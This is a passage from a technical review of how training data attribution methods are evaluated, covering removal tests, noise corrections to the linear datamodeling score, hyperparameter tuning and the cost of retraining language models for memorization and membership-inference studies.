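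Their main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, a condition most networks in LDS tests don't meet. Compression may also be less harmful in practice than the theory suggests. When Park and colleagues kept more dimensions on the cats-and-dogs data, the LDS rose and then fell. They suspect compression also acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting. The best number of dimensions was higher when they averaged over more models.

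If TRAK mainly misranks examples of similar influence, it should find the most influential examples more accurately than its LDS suggests. Testing this requires a different kind of retraining experiment.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

In a removal test, researchers delete the training examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrain, and measure how much the output changes. A better method should find examples whose removal changes the output more. These tests retrain on nearly the full dataset and depend only on the top of the ranking, while the LDS depends on the scores of all the examples, most of which have little influence.

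One retraining test measures how many training examples must be removed to flip a prediction, which is called brittle if a few are enough. Park and colleagues repeated Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 version of this test using TRAK scores from 100 models. These scores worked about as well as datamodels from 50,000 models. This fits the theory that TRAK separates large influences from small ones even though it gets their exact order wrong.

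The count is an upper limit on the number of removals needed. If deleting a method's top 200 training images flips a prediction, some other set of 20 might have done the same. If no deletion flips it, either the prediction is robust or the method has chosen the wrong images. Comparing methods on the same test images avoids this ambiguity, because the method that flips more predictions with the same number of removals has found more influential training images.

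Bae and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 test images per dataset that the models had classified correctly with all five seeds. For each test image, they tried removing up to six different numbers of training images and retrained three times after each removal. Removing the images selected by SOURCE flipped more predictions than removing those selected by the other methods. The difference was largest when training had stopped early or had two stages. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as with the LDS.

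The test took up to 1,800 training runs for each method, because each method deletes different images for each query. The 500 models for an LDS can be reused for every method and query. This difference is a large part of why the LDS became the standard measure, with removal tests as a supplement.

Removal tests can also settle disagreements between methods that looking at the examples cannot. Park and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples that each method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. Removing TRAK's choices lowered the similarity that the model assigned to the pair by 0.36. Removing the examples that the model placed closest to the pair lowered it by only 0.11, and removing TracIn's choices had no significant effect. Some of the closest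 examples had negative TRAK scores, meaning that TRAK estimated they made the pair harder to learn. One of these was a picture of a polar bear that looked like an obvious match.

The result was more surprising for a language model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on short texts and then asked about facts. An existing benchmark labels the texts that state each fact and tests whether a method ranks them highly. On a scale where 1 means that a labelled text always comes first, the keyword-matching formula BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. Park and colleagues then removed different sets of texts and retrained, using 50 queries and eight models:

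| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Those most similar according to BM25 | 10% |
| Those the benchmark labels as stating the fact | 12% |

Removing every text that the benchmark labels as stating a fact did much less damage than removing TRAK's choices. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from several texts, or learn from how a sentence is built. For example, a model could use a text about Bulgarians to work out that someone from Korea is Korean. Errors in the labels may also contribute. A benchmark that checks whether a text states the fact therefore measures something different from influence, though it may still be the right test for someone who wants a source to cite.

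A single removal test takes few training runs, so it is feasible for models too large for an LDS. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model and used MAGIC to score each token (a word or part of a word) by its effect on the model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This confirms that the top-ranked tokens matter much more than average, but one comparison cannot show whether the rest of the ranking is accurate.

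When even one retraining would take too much compute, some researchers instead take a single extra training step on the top-ranked examples. *LoRIF* found that this ranked most methods similarly to the LDS.

Removal tests have another advantage when training examples interact. Heidari and colleagues describe a case with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups have the same average influence, so a method that reports those influences exactly will predict the same output for every pair of groups, even though training on groups 1 and 3 works and training on groups 1 and 2 does not. Because the correct influences can't predict which subsets of this size will work, a method gets no credit under the LDS for reporting them.

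Ranking by individual scores also fails in the removal test. Deleting groups 1 and 2 makes the model fail and deleting groups 1 and 3 does not, but the scores don't favor either pair. Unlike the standard LDS, which first reduces every method to one score per example, a removal test accepts any set of examples, however a method chose it. A method that models interactions can therefore get credit for choosing groups 1 and 2.

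## What errors does the retraining reference itself contain?

An attribution method could perfectly predict the effect of every change to the training data and still score only about 0.77 in the usual LDS test on CIFAR-10. The test compares its predictions with averages over five training runs per subset, and those averages contain a lot of training noise. Using few subsets also lowers the score. Vary and colleagues show how to correct both errors while training fewer models. More training runs can't fix other problems that come from the test's design, such as adding up individual scores and removing half of the data.

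### How training noise lowers a correlation

For a given query, let F be the output of a model trained on a random subset, averaged over all possible seeds. F varies across subsets with variance σ²_F, and attribution methods try to predict this variation. A single training run gives F plus noise with mean zero and variance σ²_ε. Averaging R runs on the same subset reduces the noise variance to σ²_ε/R.

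The noise doesn't change the covariance between a method's predictions and the outputs, because on every subset it averages zero whatever the method predicts. It does raise the variance of the outputs from σ²_F to σ²_F + σ²_ε/R. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ²_ε/σ²_F

Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Training on more subsets does not reduce it, because the measured correlation just gets closer to the same wrong value.

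Vary and colleagues estimated λ for each query on CIFAR-10, the question-answering task QNLI, and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table uses the median λ for each dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal ratio λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Factor with 1 seed | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Factor with 5 seeds | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Factor with 20 seeds | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
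| Seeds needed for a factor of 0.95 | 32 | 2 | 4 |

The CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters, while the language models all started from the same pretrained parameters. This probably explains much of the difference in noise.

Training noise can therefore make comparisons between datasets misleading. With five seeds per subset, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, which suggests that TRAK works much better on language. Vary and colleagues followed the same training procedures, so their median values of λ, 0.77 for CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for QNLI, should apply. Dividing by these values gives about 0.35 and 0.42, so around half of the gap comes from training noise. This estimate is rough because it applies the median λ to every query.

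Comparisons between studies of the same dataset have a similar problem. A method with a true correlation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 would score about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.37 with the 20 seeds that Bae and colleagues used. A published score of 0.60 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.78 if the evaluation used five seeds, and 0.65 if it used 20.

Within one study, attenuation rarely changes which method scores highest, because it multiplies every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor. But it makes the methods look more alike, since true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.46 and 0.39 with five seeds. It also gives noisy queries less weight in the average, so a method that does especially well on those queries scores lower than it should.

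### Noisy influence estimates

The same formula applies when the reference is a list of estimated influences instead of model outputs. The signal is then the variation of the true influences across training examples, and the noise is the random error of each estimate.

The effect is negligible for the published self-influence scores. If true self-influences on CIFAR-100 have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the estimates have an error of 0.014, λ is 0.002 and the factor is 0.999. Noise in the reference therefore can't explain why the best magnitude-potential score had a rank correlation of only 0.763.

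For ordinary train-test influences estimated from 4,000 models, the factor is the 0.06 calculated earlier. If λ were known, dividing the measured correlation by 0.06 would solve the problem. One could try to estimate λ by splitting the 4,000 models into two halves and correlating the influences estimated from each. But for a single query, the expected correlation between the halves is about 0.002, while chance alone produces correlations of around 0.004, so the signal is too small to estimate from these data.

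### Subtracting the noise

When the reference consists of model outputs, estimating the noise is easy, because models trained on the same subset differ only through noise. Vary and colleagues' correction needs at least two seeds per subset:

1. For each subset, compute the mean and the variance of the outputs across seeds.
2. Average these variances over all subsets. This estimates σ²_ε.
3. Compute the variance of the means across subsets and subtract σ²_ε/R. This estimates σ²_F.
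4. Divide the covariance between the predictions and the means by the standard deviation of the predictions and the estimated σ_F.

Suppose each subset is trained with two seeds, the variance across seeds averages 3.4, and the subset means have a variance of 2.7. Noise contributes 3.4/2 = 1.7 to the variance of the means, which leaves 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0 for the signal. If the predictions have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the means, the correlation is 0.5/√2.7 = 0.30 before correcting for noise and 0.5/√1.0 = 0.5 after.

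The alternative is to average over more seeds, but for a fixed number of training runs this leaves fewer subsets. According to the error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many runs, even with the best split between seeds and subsets. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, it takes 100 times as many. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds removed much of the error that remained after plain averaging over 20.

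A researcher who wants to compare a new method with published results may need the attenuated five-seed score instead of the true one. The correction can also estimate this score, by estimating the true correlation and λ from two seeds per subset and then dividing the correlation by √(1 + λ/5). Across the three datasets, this was as accurate as training five seeds per subset and took two to five times fewer training runs.

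The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The seeds for each subset must be independent, and the attribution scores must come from other training runs. If both sides contain the same noise, their covariance rises and the score is too high.
- The error bounds also assume independent subsets. On WikiText-2, every subset used the same list of seeds. Any effect of a seed that is the same for all subsets cancels, but the results for different subsets are no longer fully independent.
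- The formula applies to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, while the LDS uses ranks. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), which is exact when predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution.

Converting a Pearson correlation to a rank correlation seems safe in practice. The conversion changes the value only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48 for example, which leaves little room for error. Over 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the average scores were within 0.006 of the values expected under a normal distribution, even though the outputs on QNLI and WikiText-2 were measurably non-normal.

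The correction is less reliable for very noisy queries, where it subtracts one large number from another. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the estimated signal fall below a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this floor leaves some attenuation uncorrected for queries with λ above 6.

Attribution scores contain noise too, since they come from one or a few trained models. An evaluation should normally leave this noise in, because users of the method will face it. Estimating the noise still helps predict how much a method would gain from averaging over more models. It can be estimated from the difference between two models' scores, where the signal cancels. For most methods, Vary and colleagues needed only two sets of scores to predict the LDS of larger averages to within 0.008. The single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 was noisier and needed five.

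### Using few subsets

Even without training noise, the rank correlation from a small number of subsets is too low on average. A subset's rank is one plus the number of other subsets below it. The rank correlation multiplies each subset's predicted rank by its actual rank, so each term in the product compares the subset with two others, one for the prediction and one for the output. These two are practically always different when the number of subsets is unlimited, but with only M subsets they are sometimes the same. The terms where they are the same lower the average because they measure Kendall's τ instead, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

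If ρ is the true rank correlation, the expected result from M subsets is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

which differs from ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1). For weak correlations in normally distributed data, τ is about two-thirds of ρ, so the score is too low by a fraction of roughly 1/(M + 1).

| True rank correlation | τ | Error, M = 4 | Error, M = 10 | Error, M = 32 | Error, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
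| 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.058 | −0.027 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.106 | −0.048 | −0.016 | −0.005 |

With the standard M = 100 subsets, the error is about 1% of the score and hardly matters, but with ten subsets it is 8 or 9%.

Random error would hide this bias for a single query. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the random error but not the bias. The random error falls less than it would if each query had its own trained models. In Vary and colleagues' experiments, bias was the larger part of the error.

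A formula that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 removes the bias without any further training:

corrected score = ((M + 1) × measured rank correlation − 3 × measured τ) / (M − 2)

The correction is right only on average. In the previous section's invented LDS example, there were five subsets and the rank correlation was 0.8. The method put eight of the ten pairs of subsets in the right order, so τ is 0.6. The corrected score is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1, even though two pairs were in the wrong order. The formula becomes useful when its results are averaged over many queries.

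On CIFAR-10, with TRAK scores from 100 models, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96. Its typical error with four subsets was 3.2%. Vary and colleagues averaged the outputs over 40 seeds in this test, but found similar gains with five seeds, and with EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE. They measured accuracy as the distance from the score for all 300 of their subsets, so the errors leave out the uncertainty in that score. The score from a new set of four subsets could therefore differ from the true value by more than 3.2%.

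### Effects that do not add up

Because the LDS adds up individual scores, interactions between training examples limit the correlation that even perfect scores can reach on noise-free outputs. The maximum for any sum is the square root of the share of variance that a linear function can explain. For the interchangeable copies described earlier, this maximum is 0.82 with two copies, 0.40 with five and 0.10 with ten.

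Researchers can raise this limit by choosing an output that is closer to additive. Park and colleagues note that an output poorly approximated by a linear function limits every method in the test. For classifiers they use the log odds of the correct class, partly because earlier work had found that linear functions predict it well. For QNLI they also removed a function that flattens large values just before the network's final layer, which raised the LDS. Vary and colleagues made the same change. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but a high LDS may not carry over to the unmodified network, or to whether the network's answers are right.

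Heidari and colleagues show that individual scores can be identical for training sets that behave very differently. In their earlier example, where a model needs group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4. The groups would have the same Shapley values in a second dataset where each group adds 1/4 to the output, whatever else is present.

| Groups in the training set | Output, first dataset | Output, second dataset | Sum of Shapley values |
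|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sums over pairs of groups are all equal, so the rank correlation is undefined even for a method that has learned the first dataset's behaviour exactly. Leaving queries with an undefined correlation out of the average would hide this problem.

Predicting the outputs directly, without first reducing a method to individual scores, avoids this and needs no extra retraining. Heidari and colleagues compared the two approaches on a reasoning task designed to have strong interactions among eight groups of training data. They fitted datamodels to 128 subsets and tested them on unseen subsets of four groups.

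| Datamodel | LDS (sum of Shapley values) | Rank correlation of direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor network, CP form | 0.282 | 0.571 |
| Tensor network, hierarchical form | 0.403 | 0.755 |

The best nonlinear datamodel has only a slightly higher LDS than the linear one, although the correlation between its direct predictions and the outputs is more than twice as high. The CP form has a lower LDS than the linear datamodel even though its direct predictions correlate better with the outputs. This reversal is uncertain because the CP form's LDS varied a lot between repeats.

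The effect will be smaller where training examples interact less. Most attribution methods produce only one score per example, so the sum of those scores is their natural prediction. The LDS is a poor test mainly for methods built to capture interactions.

### One badly scaled score

Adding up scores also lets a single mistake affect every prediction. Suppose a method scores 50,000 training examples for a query and gets all but one right. The correct scores are typically about 0.001 in size, but one irrelevant example gets 0.22. If each subset contains half the data, this one score adds about as much variance to the predictions as all the others combined, and the LDS falls from 1 to about 0.67.

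Because the LDS compares ranks, a single wrong score can lower it only so far. If the wrong score is far larger than 0.22, every subset that contains the example ranks above every subset that doesn't, but the order within each half is still right, so the LDS falls only to 0.5. An ordinary correlation would fall towards zero. A second wrong score, much larger than the first, would halve the LDS again, to 0.25.

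The same mistake would barely affect a removal test, because someone who deletes the 400 highest-ranked examples still removes 399 that matter. A low LDS therefore doesn't rule out a good shortlist. Checking how much the LDS changes when the largest scores are capped would show whether a few of them are responsible for the low value.

Methods such as TracIn multiply gradients together, so very long gradients can produce oversized scores. Park and colleagues also tested a version of TracIn that rescales all gradients to the same length, and its LDS was generally indistinguishable from TracIn's. Very long gradients are therefore probably not the main reason for TracIn's low LDS in their tests.

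### From half the data to nearly all of it

When Park and colleagues tested their TRAK scores for cats and dogs at α = 0.75 instead of 0.5, the correlation fell somewhat. Some loss is expected even if the scores carry over perfectly. If effects are additive, the variance of the outputs across subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), which is 0.25 at α = 0.5 and 0.19 at α = 0.75. The signal variance therefore shrinks by a quarter, and if training noise stays the same, λ rises by a third. Park and colleagues trained only one model per subset for this test, so noise mattered more than in their main results. With the λ measured on full CIFAR-10, the factor would fall from 0.48 to 0.42, a drop of 11%.

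The effect is much stronger when the subsets are closer to the full dataset. At α = 0.99, the signal variance is 25 times smaller than at α = 0.5, so λ on CIFAR-10 would be around 87. Five seeds would then give a factor of 0.23 instead of 0.77, and restoring it to 0.77 would take about 126 seeds per subset. The sharp drop that Bae and colleagues found when they removed single examples may therefore partly reflect noise. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this problem when removing 1% of the data by using the same seed for every run.

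A test at α = 0.75 still leaves out a quarter of the training examples rather than a few. Park and colleagues cite their removal experiments as evidence for the case where only a few are removed, but those experiments test only the examples that TRAK ranks highest.

The correct scores for duplicate examples depend on α, the fraction of the training data in each subset. A method that correctly estimates leave-one-out influence gives each of two exact copies a score of zero, because the other copy remains when one is removed. In an LDS test with half the data, about a quarter of the subsets lack both copies, and the method scores lower because it can't predict the effect of removing both.

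The choice of α may also favour some methods over others. TRAK averages over models trained on random halves of the data, partly to handle duplicates better, while Vary and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores from models trained on all the data. A test at α = 0.5 therefore matches TRAK's training conditions, but α would need to be close to 1 to match those used for EK-FAC.

### Unequal tuning

A comparison of attribution methods can depend on who chose each method's settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, point out that benchmarks mostly use the settings from the papers that introduced each method. They varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA on images of handwritten digits, images of cats and dogs, and WikiText-2, and computed the LDS each time from 50 retrained models.

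One of the most important settings is regularisation, a small constant that influence functions add to the curvature matrix before inverting it. Without it, directions in which the loss barely curves can dominate the result. For one version of influence functions, raising the constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS, a larger change than many of the reported differences between methods.

Good settings also depended on the dataset and on each other. Computing scores from a network after five epochs worked best on the digits but poorly on cats and dogs. In some cases, further training made the scores worse, which remains unexplained. TRAK needed more regularisation when it kept more dimensions of the gradients, but with enough regularisation, keeping more dimensions improved the LDS. This may explain why the LDS fell in Park and colleagues' results once TRAK kept too many dimensions.

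The stopping point of an iterative solver is an easy setting to overlook. Wang and colleagues note in their work on ASTRA that stopping early acts like extra regularisation. Too little regularisation can let errors in the low-curvature directions dominate, while too much discards the useful information in those directions. This is consistent with the single peak that the hyperparameter study often found as regularisation increased.

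Park and colleagues' comparison of TRAK with older methods shows how hard it is to treat methods equally. While designing TRAK, they tested it mainly on the cats-and-dogs data. On CIFAR-10, they chose how many of TRAK's scores to keep by maximising the LDS on the models that TRAK already used. They took most settings for influence functions from earlier work, but increased the number of solver steps. They also averaged the older methods over several models where this helped. These choices don't rule out a real advantage for TRAK in 2023, but part of that advantage may come from better tuning.

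Studies that use the same settings can get closely matching results. Vary and colleagues got an LDS for EK-FAC on WikiText-2 within 0.004 of an earlier result for the same setup.

A fairer comparison would tune every method with the same effort, using some of the retrained subsets to choose settings and the rest to compute the final score. This takes no extra retraining, because all methods and settings share the same reference models. It would show how well each method can perform when a reference is available. Someone applying a method to a new dataset usually has no retrained models to tune on, so results with default settings may be the better guide for them. The hyperparameter study proposes a way to choose the regularisation of influence functions without retraining, which worked well for several variants, but there is still no equivalent for the other settings.

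## Can the method be used on language models?

Retraining on random subsets works for language models that are small enough to train hundreds of times. Researchers have used it to measure memorization in models with around 100 million parameters and to build references for attribution methods on fine-tuned models. For a model with billions of parameters trained from scratch, even the 500 runs of a standard LDS evaluation take too much computation. Researchers use substitutes for these larger models, but most comparisons of the substitutes with retraining have used small models.

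### The cost of retraining

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on halves of the data, at 17 seconds each on one A100 graphics processor. That comes to about 1,400 processor-hours, or a week on a machine with eight processors.

Training even a small language model takes much longer. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained models with 140 million parameters on about 2.8 billion tokens each. That is 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one run would take about five hours on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed, or 125 trillion operations per second.

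| Model | One run | 500 runs | 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, half the data | 17 seconds | 2.4 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Language model, 140 million parameters | 5.2 hours | 2,600 hours | 1.6 million hours |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 270 hours | 130,000 hours | 80 million hours |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 13,000 hours | 6.5 million hours | 3.9 billion hours |

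The computation grows with the square of the model's size, because a larger model also needs more tokens.

The same number of runs would also give worse datamodels. On CIFAR-10, 300,000 runs amount to six per training image. Hayes and colleagues drew the training data for their 140-million-parameter models from a pool of 14 million texts, so six runs per text would require 84 million. With only 300,000 runs, the correlation for a difference of means could be at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

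Estimating self-influence and the LDS takes far fewer runs, because their precision doesn't depend on the number of training examples. By this estimate, 500 runs of the 140-million-parameter model would take less than twice the computation that Ilyas and colleagues used. Correcting for training noise can reduce the number of runs further.

### Pretraining on random subsets

To study counterfactual memorization, Zhang and colleagues used the first 2.1 million documents from each of RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. The output they measured was the share of a document's tokens that the model predicted correctly from the preceding ones. This is much less noisy than a single right-or-wrong answer because it averages over the whole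 document.

The documents with the highest self-influence were mostly unconventional texts, such as articles in capital letters, tables, and pages in several languages. News reports of specific events came next. Pages built from a template scored low. One article in capital letters had a self-influence of 0.65, while two near-identical reports on stock options had about 0.04 each. Among the 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower self-influence (correlation −0.39).

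The hardest documents also had low self-influence, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. On average, the models predicted only 44% to 66% of the tokens in their own training documents. Difficulty and self-influence therefore clearly differ, unlike on CIFAR-100, so a proxy that tracks difficulty would wrongly rank badly formatted text among the most memorized.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the influence of training documents on validation documents. For a typical validation document, no training document had a noticeable influence. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost identical texts. One article appeared in both sets under web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". The training copy's influence on the validation copy equalled its self-influence, 0.378. Pairs with intermediate influence were often reports of the same event.

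Paired documents with an influence below 0.02 had no visible connection, likely because of noise. The largest of two million estimates that contain only noise is typically about five standard deviations above zero, so a standard deviation of 0.004 could produce a false influence of 0.02.

These models went through their training data 60 times, far more than most language models do. Their accuracy on validation documents had begun to fall after about five passes. Self-influence grew with the number of passes, so the scores probably overstate how much a model memorizes in a single pass.

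Hayes and colleagues came closer to normal pretraining. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters on random halves of pools of up to 100 million C4 texts, in most cases with a single pass. They studied membership inference, the kind of privacy attack that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The attack compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, usually 128, about half of which trained on that text. Training on random halves is the subsample-and-retrain design at α = 0.5, and the same losses could also be used to compute self-influence.

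The attacks had limited success when models were trained for one pass over the data. Their AUC, here the chance that a text from the training set gets a higher score than one from outside it, was at most 0.70 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest. The attacks worked much better when the training data was repeated. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

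These figures give a rough idea of how many models are needed to estimate self-influence. Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss by the same number of standard deviations for every text, and that losses are normally distributed across models. The AUC of 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model then corresponds to a self-influence of 0.74 standard deviations, and the AUC of 0.553 for the largest model to 0.19. An estimate from 128 models has a random error of about 0.18, which is a quarter of the typical self-influence for the 85-million-parameter model but about as large as the self-influence for the largest. Reducing the error to a quarter of the self-influence for the largest model would take around 2,000 models of that size, or more than 500,000 processor-hours.

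When training makes a single pass over the data, a text's effect also depends on its position in the training order. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were generally easier to detect. If the order is random, self-influence averages over early and late positions, so it may not describe a particular model trained on the text in its last few batches. The attack's success on individual texts also varied across repeated experiments. The chance of correctly identifying a training text had an average standard deviation of 0.143, enough to change the classification of many texts.

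An attack may be able to detect that a text was in the training data even if the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 of which actually were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to reproduce, it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the exact continuation.

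A much smaller experiment gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, points out that when two models are trained on complementary random halves of the data, exactly one of them has been trained on any given text. If both models use the same training procedure, the difference between their outputs estimates the text's self-influence at α = 0.5. The estimate for a single text depends heavily on the random split and seeds, but averaging over thousands of texts, such as all those from one website, removes much of this noise. Two models may therefore be enough to show that one source is memorized more than another.

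### Fine-tuning and public banks of results

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, so each run takes much less time. This makes it possible to compute a complete table of influences. Meeus and colleagues used their 1,000 fine-tuned models to compute all 2.25 million influences among 1,500 question-and-answer records.

The full table helps explain low self-influences. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For records with near-duplicates, which the researchers made by changing one token of the answer, the ratio was 1.3. A low self-influence together with several influences of similar size therefore suggests that other records can replace the record, rather than that the model failed to learn it.

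Vary and colleagues built two sets of results from fine-tuned language models. For the first, they divided the WikiText-2 articles into 4,656 chunks and fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 400 random halves, with 20 seeds each. Each of the 8,000 runs took only 873 steps of eight chunks. For the second, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on 400 halves of a set of 50,000 question-answering examples, again with 20 seeds each.

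Both banks are public, so a researcher can compute the LDS of a new attribution method without retraining any models. The banks cover 481 queries for GPT-2 and 2,000 for BERT. Adding more would require the trained models. Ilyas and colleagues have also released predictions from four million image networks, which cover several values of α.

The GPT-2 bank is designed for evaluating methods and would be less useful for estimating influences. Its 8,000 runs use only 400 different subsets. If the effects of the chunks are additive, a difference of means computed from these runs would predict the average outputs for new subsets with a correlation of about 0.28. If each run had used a different subset, the correlation would have been about 0.74, well above the 0.464 that Vary and colleagues measured for EK-FAC influence functions with ten models. For small fine-tuning datasets, retraining can therefore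 compete with gradient-based methods at estimating influence, as well as serving as the reference.

A reference made by repeating only the fine-tuning measures only the influence of the fine-tuning data. Every run starts from the same pretrained model, so what the model learned in pretraining is present both in the runs that include a given document and in the runs that leave it out. If the pretraining data also contained a copy of that document, the document's estimated influence may be close to zero even though the text has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

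### Smaller models in place of large ones

Retraining a small model and applying the results to a large one saves much computation. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models alike. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from methods that select useful data. For each of six test datasets, they then correlated the losses of small and large models across the ten training sets.

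The losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter model, although training the smaller model took 175 times less computation. A 40-million-parameter model, which took 370 times less, tracked the large model well on four of the test datasets but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which consist of factual questions. Even on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a short text, where small models did no better than guessing, their losses correlated strongly with those of the large model.

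By the earlier estimate, 500 runs would take about 430 processor-hours with the 57-million-parameter model and 77,000 with the large one. But this evidence comes from changing the whole training set, which has a much larger effect than removing one document. With only ten training sets, an observed correlation of 0.9 could plausibly mean a true correlation anywhere from 0.6 to 0.98. Agreement on individual test examples was also less consistent. It was high for most examples in HellaSwag but weaker in SQuAD.

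Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to individual training examples only on image networks. They used TRAK scores computed from small networks to predict the outputs of the largest network. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only once the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller. These results are encouraging, but at an LDS of 0.21 TRAK misses most of the differences between subsets, and small networks may not predict the differences it misses.

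The small model also has to resemble the large one in design. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that attribution scores carried over well between models of different sizes from the same architecture family, but not between different architectures, even when the substitute learned to imitate the target model's outputs. They also found that untrained networks can give informative scores, so a moderate LDS does not prove that a substitute has learned the same things as the large model.

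### Removing groups of documents

Including or removing whole groups of documents can also reduce the number of training runs. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes two studies by Pappu and colleagues that trained fewer models by leaving out entire subsets of the data used to test for memorization.

The effect of a group of documents is easier to measure than the effect of a single document because it is larger. Suppose each of 1,000 related documents lowers the loss on a query by 0.0001, so the whole group lowers it by 0.1. If training noise causes most of the variation between runs, measuring the group's effect to the same relative precision takes a millionth as many models as measuring one document's. The reduction is smaller if most of the variation comes from which other groups are included. The result doesn't show which of the 1,000 documents matter, so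 groups are more useful for deciding whether to keep a data source than for tracing an answer to a particular page.

The groups can also come from an attribution method. *LoRIF* tested this with GPT-2 small on 232,585 sequences of WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles. For each of ten queries, it removed the sequences that a method ranked highest or lowest and trained three new models. The table shows the average change in perplexity on the query. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, and a lower perplexity is better.

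| Sequences removed | Highest-ranked by LoRIF | Highest-ranked by LoGRA | Lowest-ranked by LoRIF | Lowest-ranked by LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Removing data also shortens training, which could raise perplexity by itself. But removing the lowest-ranked 10% of sequences shortens training as much as removing the highest-ranked 10%, and it lowered perplexity. The gap of about 10 points between the two must therefore come from the choice of sequences. This is strong evidence that both methods can identify large groups of helpful and harmful sequences.

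The experiment gives much weaker evidence about which method is better. For the highest-ranked sequences, the difference between LoRIF and LoGRA was clearly distinguishable from chance only at 25%. The comparison took 480 training runs for ten queries, about as many as an LDS evaluation needs to cover hundreds of queries and any number of methods.

### The tail-patch test

For models too large to retrain even once, *LoRIF* uses the method described earlier of taking an extra training step on the top-ranked examples. Chang and colleagues introduced this as the tail-patch test, which measures how much the probability of the query's text rises. They took a separate step for each example and averaged the results. *LoRIF* puts all the examples into one batch, so it needs only one step per query.

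The paper checked the tail-patch test against retraining by comparing its scores with LDS results for various methods and settings on GPT-2 small. The LDS came from the usual 500 models, each trained on half of WikiText-103. The paper reports a "strong linear alignment" between the two measures but gives no correlation coefficient. Similarity of representations, the only method shown that does not use gradients, was furthest from the trend.

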